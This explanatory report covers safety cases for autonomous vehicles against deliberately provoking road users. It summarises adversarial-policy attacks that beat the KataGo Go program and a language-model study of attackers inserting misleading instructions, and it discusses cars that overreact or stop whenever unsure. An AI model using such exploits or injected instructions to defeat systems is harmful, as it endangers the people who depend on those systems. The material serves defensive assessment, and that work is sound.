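AlignADV has another vehicle follow one of 32 paths generated for each recorded scene. A rule-based expert driver that knows the future movements of every vehicle attempts each path. The researchers tuned the path generator to prefer paths that the expert could survive while completing at least 85% of its route. This cut the number of impossible paths from 606 to 20, although the original generator already produced survivable ones 96% of the time. An expert with perfect foresight can survive situations that no competent and careful driver would, so this test of avoidability is more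 lenient than replaying a crash with a reference driver.

AlignADV also predicts which scenes the car is most likely to fail, based partly on how the car responds to 149 standard situations, and trains the car on those scenes more often. When the predictor was most confident of a failure, it was right 88.5% of the time. The researchers trained each car on 382 scenes and tested it on 98 others.

| Training | Crash rate in normal scenes | Crash rate in adversarial scenes |
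|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| Attacks chosen only to cause crashes | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Avoidable attacks, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Avoidable attacks, aimed at current weaknesses (AlignADV) | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Retraining reduced crashes in scenes the car had not seen, without making its driving worse in normal traffic. The car also completed more of its route, but it still crashed in nearly a third of adversarial scenes. Its crash rate in those scenes was 4.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary adversarial training, while results typically varied by 2 to 3.5 points between repeated training runs of the two methods.

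Mei and colleagues finalized the attack generator before they trained the car, so their results do not show how the car would perform against a new adversary trained to beat the finished version. Researchers have done that kind of test most thoroughly in the board game Go.

### Go programs against opponents who make only legal moves

Go resembles driving among lawful adversaries because an opponent can make only legal moves. It should also be a favourable case for the defender, since the best programs play far better than any human and train by playing against themselves.

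In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's move in any position but could not see the program's internal settings.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. They repeated the training and got an adversary that lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo was playing well above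 the level of the best humans. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a blind spot, much as a mediocre driver could exploit a car that drives better than most people. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, so a system's own confidence is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

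One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. An attack that takes a lot of computing to find can therefore be easy to copy, and a hostile driver would need only a description of the manoeuvre.

### What happened when the Go programs were retrained

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The old adversary then won less often, and in one test it won none of 50 games. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the improved program.

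Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically:

| Defence | Wins for earlier attacks | Wins for a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the ring attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attack on the program trained with ring positions needed only 8% of the computing used for the defence, and the attack that beat the nine-round program needed 26%. Another adversary, which had not seen the intermediate rounds, won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defence's computing. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, and people find the differences easy to deal with. In the one completely new attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the adversary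 won 91% of games.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo examined more positions per move. The adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, another attack won 65% of games at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536. A later attack still won 56% at 65,536 against a newer KataGo.

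Retraining therefore stopped the particular attack but not others similar to it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

The comparison with driving has limits. The Go adversaries practised against exact copies of the program, which a hostile driver could do only with open-source or leaked software. A car crash also endangers the attacker, and a formally verified safety layer can rule out some crashes even if the learned planner has weaknesses. But a car meets far more varied situations than a Go program does, and its developers have less room for error.

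More recent results with language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, the attacker to insert misleading instructions and the defender to resist them. The defender became steadily more resistant to attacks kept out of its training. However, a new attacker trained against the finished model is a harder test, and the Go defences failed it.

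The paper also reports that attackers trained against a single defender did worse against others. A manufacturer that keeps testing updates against the same old adversary may therefore see its crash count fall without the vehicle becoming much safer. It should freeze each release and train a new adversary against it, using at least as much computing as before. If finding a crash takes ten times as many runs as it did for the previous release, that is better evidence of progress than the vehicle avoiding the old crashes when they are replayed.

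## Writing the safety case and having it judged

A safety case covering lawful adversaries combines the proofs, search results and crash decisions into one argument and lists what each part depends on. An assessor who disagrees with the conclusion should be able to find the exact claim or assumption that is wrong.

### A worked fragment

Suppose a manufacturer has a car that responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² or harder on a dry road. The top claim of its safety case has two parts. The first is that, on dry motorways at up to 25 m/s, the current software release avoids every collision with a lawful adversary that a competent and careful driver would avoid, or that a car with this response time and these brakes could avoid. The second is that no lawful road user can hold the car up for more than 30 seconds before a remote operator starts to deal with the delay.

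The adversary set allows other drivers to enter the lane at any gap and to brake at up to 8 m/s² at any moment. Their indicators may be on, off or misleading. They may not speed or cross solid lines. Hard braking without a reason is unlawful, but the set includes it because the autonomous car often cannot detect whether the driver ahead has a reason.

The manufacturer chose both reference drivers in UN Regulation No. 157 before testing began, to decide which collisions count. A crash counts if either driver, or a simulated car with the stated response time and brakes, would have avoided it.

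| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At the safe distance or beyond, no braking by the car ahead causes a crash | RSS proof, and checks that the software keeps the distance | The car's brakes and response time are as good as stated |
| 2. After a closer cut-in, the car avoids every collision that counts | Closed-loop simulation and track tests with signals on, off and false | The sensors notice sideways movement in time |
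| 3. A new search against this release finds no crash that counts | Logs of 60 independent searches | No hostile driver searches better than the algorithm |
| 4. Every excused crash was unavoidable | A register of all crashes, with their replays | The reference drivers suit the situation |
| 5. Nobody can lawfully delay the car beyond the limit | Tests with false signals and blocked lanes | Remote operators answer in time |
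| 6. The manufacturer notices a new exploit before it spreads | Fleet data, and drills with a planted exploit | The exploit leaves a trace in the data |

In the running example, sub-claim 1 covers gaps of 44 m or more and sub-claim 2 covers shorter gaps. Only the first has a proof, and because the second relies on tests, sub-claim 3 covers the search for movements that the tests missed, and sub-claim 6 covers movements that nobody had thought of when the manufacturer wrote the case.

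### The 10 m cut-in as evidence

The cut-in at 10 m and 20 m/s belongs under sub-claim 2. The table compares the car at its stated performance with the Japanese reference driver.

| What the other car does after entering | Automated car | Reference driver | Entry in the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 20 m/s | Avoids it | Avoids it | Must avoid |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | Avoids it by 8 cm | Hits it at about 9 m/s | Must avoid, on the car's own performance |
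| Brakes at 4 m/s² | Hits it at about 4.6 m/s | Hits it at about 10 m/s | Unavoidable, recorded |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | Hits it at 8 m/s | Hits it at about 12 m/s | Unavoidable, recorded |

A margin of 8 cm is too small to rely on, so the manufacturer should state a longer response time than it measures. If the car actually responds in 0.4 seconds, it has about 1.4 m to spare in the second row.

This entry would fail if the manufacturer assumed that other drivers signal. Suppose its car responds to an indicator with the gentle braking described earlier, which leaves a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s. The manufacturer could then claim that the car would avoid a crash if the other car brakes at up to about 4.4 m/s². The claim would be false, despite correct arithmetic, because a driver who brakes that hard without having signalled would be hit at about 5.4 m/s (19 km/h).

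Sub-claim 3 would also fail if the search used only adversaries that signal, and so would sub-claim 5 if the tests included no false signals. Sub-claim 1 would still hold, because the RSS formula does not consider indicators.

### What an assessor should ask

An assessor can work through the fragment in the order below. Each answer limits what later ones can mean, so a poor early answer is a reason to stop.

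1. Which software release, roads and weather does the case cover?
2. Where did each limit on other road users come from, and which movements did the manufacturer consider and leave out?
3. Which collisions count, and did the manufacturer fix the reference drivers before it saw any results?
4. What does each proof assume about the car, and who measured it on a real one, with worn tyres and dirty sensors?
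5. Which claims change when the testers remove or fake every signal?
6. How many runs and restarts did the search have, and how many did it need to find a weakness that the engineers had planted?
7. Where is the list of excused crashes?
8. How long can one person hold the car up, and what happens then?
9. Which event reopens the case, who decides, and how soon?

The assessor should also choose some test movements that the manufacturer has not seen. Otherwise, the whole assessment checks the manufacturer's imagination against itself.

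### Four common faults

A manufacturer may define the adversary set to include only behavior its planner already handles. The sign of this is a limit set exactly where the car starts to fail, with no basis in traffic data or physics. In the example, a manufacturer might assume that drivers who cut in brake at no more than 3 m/s². An assessor can check by raising each limit by a fifth and rerunning the tests. At 3.6 m/s², its car hits the other car at about 3.5 m/s, so the limit reflects what the car can handle rather than how people drive.

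The car can also rely on turn signals through its prediction module, even when the developer claims in the safety case that it does not. Suppose the module recognises a lane change 0.2 seconds after the sideways movement starts if the driver has signalled, and 0.7 seconds after if not. If drivers signal in 60% of test cases, the average is 0.4 seconds, within the stated 0.5. But recognition always takes 0.7 seconds for a driver who never signals, and if that driver then brakes at 3 m/s², the car hits them at about 4 m/s. The assessor should ask for separate response times with and without signals, and for the slowest times as well as the average.

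Some manufacturers may discard unavoidable crashes without recording them. Their reports then list the avoidable crashes but not the total number the search found. A register also matters because crashes in the third row of the table may become avoidable once faster sensors cut the response time, and without the recordings nobody would know which ones to test again.

American manufacturers have a reason not to keep such a register. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that the documents required by the UN rules could create an "unprecedented legal burden" when combined with the wide access that American courts give to company records. It wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. That request has some merit here, since a manufacturer that expects its register of excused crashes to appear in court may stop keeping one. The register should also stay out of any public version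 of the safety case, because a hostile driver could use it as a manual.

The easiest fault to find is a search that the manufacturer ran once, on old software, because the release number in the search log differs from the one in the vehicle. The retrained Go programs show why each release needs its own search, even if the manufacturer argues that the update was small.

### What the UN regulations require

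The two UN regulations on automated driving contain the same technical requirements but take effect in different ways. The UN's vehicle-standards forum established GTR No. 26 on 24 June 2026, by a consensus vote that included the European Union, Britain, the United States and China, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should then start the process of adopting some or all of a global regulation into its own law, or explain in writing why it cannot.

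UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. It should take effect at the end of January 2027, when the objection period ends, unless too many countries object. UN News gave "roughly one month" from the June vote, which conflicts with the United Nations notice for this regulation. Countries cannot adopt the guidance on interpreting the regulation before March 2027, so assessors may have to judge the first applications without it.

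The requirements follow a vehicle from development into service:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Runs documented processes for managing risk, including risk from suppliers | Audits them |
| Credible tests | Shows that its simulations, track tests and road tests are reliable | Assesses the test tools |
| Safety case | Sets out claims, arguments and evidence, with an independent review | Assesses the case |
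| Confirmatory testing | Provides the vehicle or simulation | May run its own tests |
| In-service monitoring | Reports occurrences and trends | Follows up the reports |

Simulation credibility matters most for lawful adversaries, since nearly all of the adversarial search takes place in simulation. The Alliance complained that the draft covered even the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools, and that it gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second objection is stronger, because a tool can reproduce ordinary braking well and still be wrong at the edge of tyre grip, where an adversarial search ends up. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the worst movements on a track and report how far the results differ from the simulation, in metres and in impact speed.

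The Alliance also pointed out that the draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, and recommended allowing a separate internal team. An internal reviewer understands the software better but is more likely to share the engineers' beliefs about what drivers do. Whether internal or external, a reviewer who tries to make the car fail is more useful for this part of the case than one who checks the paperwork.

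Confirmatory testing is the authority's best chance to look for what the manufacturer missed, but it is optional for each country. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. They could test virtually, and inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. The proposal would not prevent assessors from running their own adversarial search, provided the manufacturer's simulator can handle it.

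Some requirements may be hard to enforce. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. The working group has until January 2028 to produce intermediate drafts and until January 2029 to finish amendments, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of its mandate.

### Deliberate behaviour and the limit on caution

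Neither NHTSA's outline of the draft nor the consumer organisation Consumer Reports' (2026) mentions people who provoke the vehicle on purpose. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules set no single performance figure, so they don't prescribe a cut-in test for hostile drivers either. The most relevant requirement is for the safety case to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance objected that the draft does not explain how to measure foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough, which in its view creates "an infinite test space".

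An adversary set answers that objection by turning an open-ended duty into a stated range of movements. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the range, so the assessor has to judge whether it is wide enough. People have already cut in on driverless taxis and stood in their way, and the press has reported it, so it would be difficult to argue in 2026 that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

Two proposals for the guidance could make the range of behaviours too narrow. The European Commission suggested that tests should capture a "sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviours" among other road users. That excludes movements that nobody has made yet but that a search can find. SAE proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. For deliberate behaviour, the analysis should consider how easily someone could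 repeat the movement instead of how often it occurs.

The regulations also limit how cautious a vehicle can be. Consumer Reports lists avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic among the draft's requirements. Without this rule, a manufacturer could build a car that stops whenever it is unsure and still satisfy most claims about collisions. A car that overreacts to cut-ins as often as Autoware did in the Michigan tests might pass sub-claim 2 but fail sub-claim 5.

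It is unclear how much disruption is unreasonable. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that the rule allows normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. The proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, does not deal with disruption caused by a third party. If a pedestrian blocks a driverless taxi for six minutes, the cars behind it are stuck, and the taxi's manufacturer could reasonably blame the pedestrian.

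Sub-claim 5 avoids that dispute by comparing the car with a careful driver, as the collision standard does. A careful driver blocked by a pedestrian would sound the horn, wait a little and then look for a way round. If that takes 40 seconds and the automated car needs four minutes, the extra delay is attributed to the car, whoever caused the blockage.

### The position in the EU, Britain, the United States and China

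| Place | Who judges the vehicle before use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority or its technical service | Own rules for fully automated vehicles, extended in 2026 to automated valet parking |
| Britain | A type-approval authority, then the transport secretary | Ten draft safety principles, and authorisation details still to come |
| United States | The manufacturer, with state permits in places such as California | Voluntary federal guidance under revision |
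| China | The government, for each vehicle type | Mandatory national standard, published on 30 July 2026 |

The European Union comes closest to judging a full safety case before sale. Its rules on automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The lifetime requirement helps with adversarial road users because a manufacturer cannot meet it with evidence about how people drove before the car went on sale.

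After type approval, British law adds an authorisation stage to decide whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, followed by regulation in use. The Department for Transport published its draft principles in June 2026. Under one of them, human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired and undistracted and should follow the traffic rules, and the data should come from comparable places. This would help an assessor reject a reference driver based on average traffic.

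Another draft principle, which asks vehicles to behave predictably and communicate their intentions clearly, could help hostile drivers. A car that always yields is very predictable, whereas the Sequential Chicken strategy deliberately makes the car less predictable by having it sometimes refuse to yield. The automated car would also have to announce its movements to people who don't need to announce theirs. A manufacturer can reconcile the principle with protection against hostile drivers by keeping the car's signals and ordinary driving predictable while making sure that no predictable response lets a hostile driver cause a collision.

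In the United States, no federal official approves the safety case. NHTSA is consulting on new voluntary guidance from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027. The guidance may include chapters on the safety case, testing methods and monitoring in service. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical capacity to review cases before deployment, and would prefer audits afterwards. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

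The argument for outside review is stronger for lawful adversaries than for component faults. A manufacturer has good reason to find a brake defect that affects all its customers, but it may fail, even in good faith, to imagine how someone would abuse its car.

A state that requires permits for driverless cars can take a fleet off the road without waiting for a federal recall. California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before they test or deploy driverless cars on public roads. In October 2023, the department suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first.

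China's standard, GB 44721:2026, covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and are more detailed, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Detailed rules make it easier to compare results between manufacturers, but an assessor there would still need to test some movements that are not in the standard.

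### Catching a new exploit

Sub-claim 6 is the hardest to support, because most exploits will not cause a crash at first. Consumer Reports explains that the draft regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant and critical events within a short period, and report wider trends periodically. The thresholds for the more urgent reports include injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that need towing. If a driver cuts in, makes the car brake hard and drives away, the incident meets neither threshold.

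The manufacturer therefore has to watch for near misses. Suppose its cars in one city record 20 hard-braking events after cut-ins in a normal week. Then somebody discovers an exploit, and attempts double each week, starting with one.

| Week | Attempts | All hard braking after cut-ins | Events of the same kind as the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
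| 4 | 8 | 28 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 36 | 17 |

Chance alone would take the weekly total from 20 to 34 or more only about once in 400 weeks, so an alarm set at 34 goes off in week 5. If the manufacturer groups events by the other car's movement, and events in this group normally happen once a week, an alarm set at 5 is about as reliable and goes off in week 3. But with 100 groups, there would be a false alarm about every three weeks, and someone would have to look at each one.

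Those two weeks matter because attempts keep increasing while engineers work on a repair. If the repair takes four weeks from the alarm, attempts reach 64 a week with the early alarm and 256 with the late one. If one attempt in ten ends in a crash, that is about 6 crashes a week against 26. Four weeks is also too long to leave the fleet unrestricted, so the manufacturer should be able to restrict it within a day, for example by lowering speeds or avoiding the road where the attempts cluster, even though this gives a hostile driver some of what they want.

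The European Commission tested simple indicators of danger on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But drivers routinely cut in close ahead of Waymo's cars, mostly without danger, so an alarm based on distance would go off constantly. A better indicator combines distance with the braking that follows and whether the same vehicle or place appears repeatedly.

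The manufacturer also needs to know when a car got stuck without crashing. Consumer Reports wants reports to include remote assistance use and miles driven. If calls for remote help per thousand miles rise at one junction, people may be blocking cars there, which crash reports would not show.

The operational design domain (ODD) lists roads and weather, so it will not reveal a change in how other drivers treat the car. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, pointed out in its comments on the guidance that the ODD has no definition of traffic behaviour, and proposed adding the term alongside traffic laws. Under the present wording, a district can stay inside the ODD even after half its drivers have learned to exploit the car.

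After an alarm, engineers have to reproduce the event. Japan's paper on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task, lists poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding root causes as concerns. The manufacturer should therefore keep every software release it has deployed, along with the sensor data and the other road user's movements, so that it can replay the encounter on the software that was driving. It can then try similar movements before repairing anything.

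The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's own processes, which would avoid new approval each time a model changes. Manufacturers could then release fixes sooner, but they could also release new weaknesses if their processes did not require a fresh search for weaknesses for each release. An authority that accepts the idea should therefore require this search.

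To reopen the case, the manufacturer goes back to the claim that the exploit disproved. If the movement lay inside the adversary set, sub-claim 2 or 3 was false and the manufacturer has to repair the car. If it lay outside, the set was too narrow, and the manufacturer has to widen it and repeat the proof, the search and the replays. Either way, the old top claim no longer holds for the cars already on the road, and the manufacturer should tell the authority without waiting for the next periodic report.
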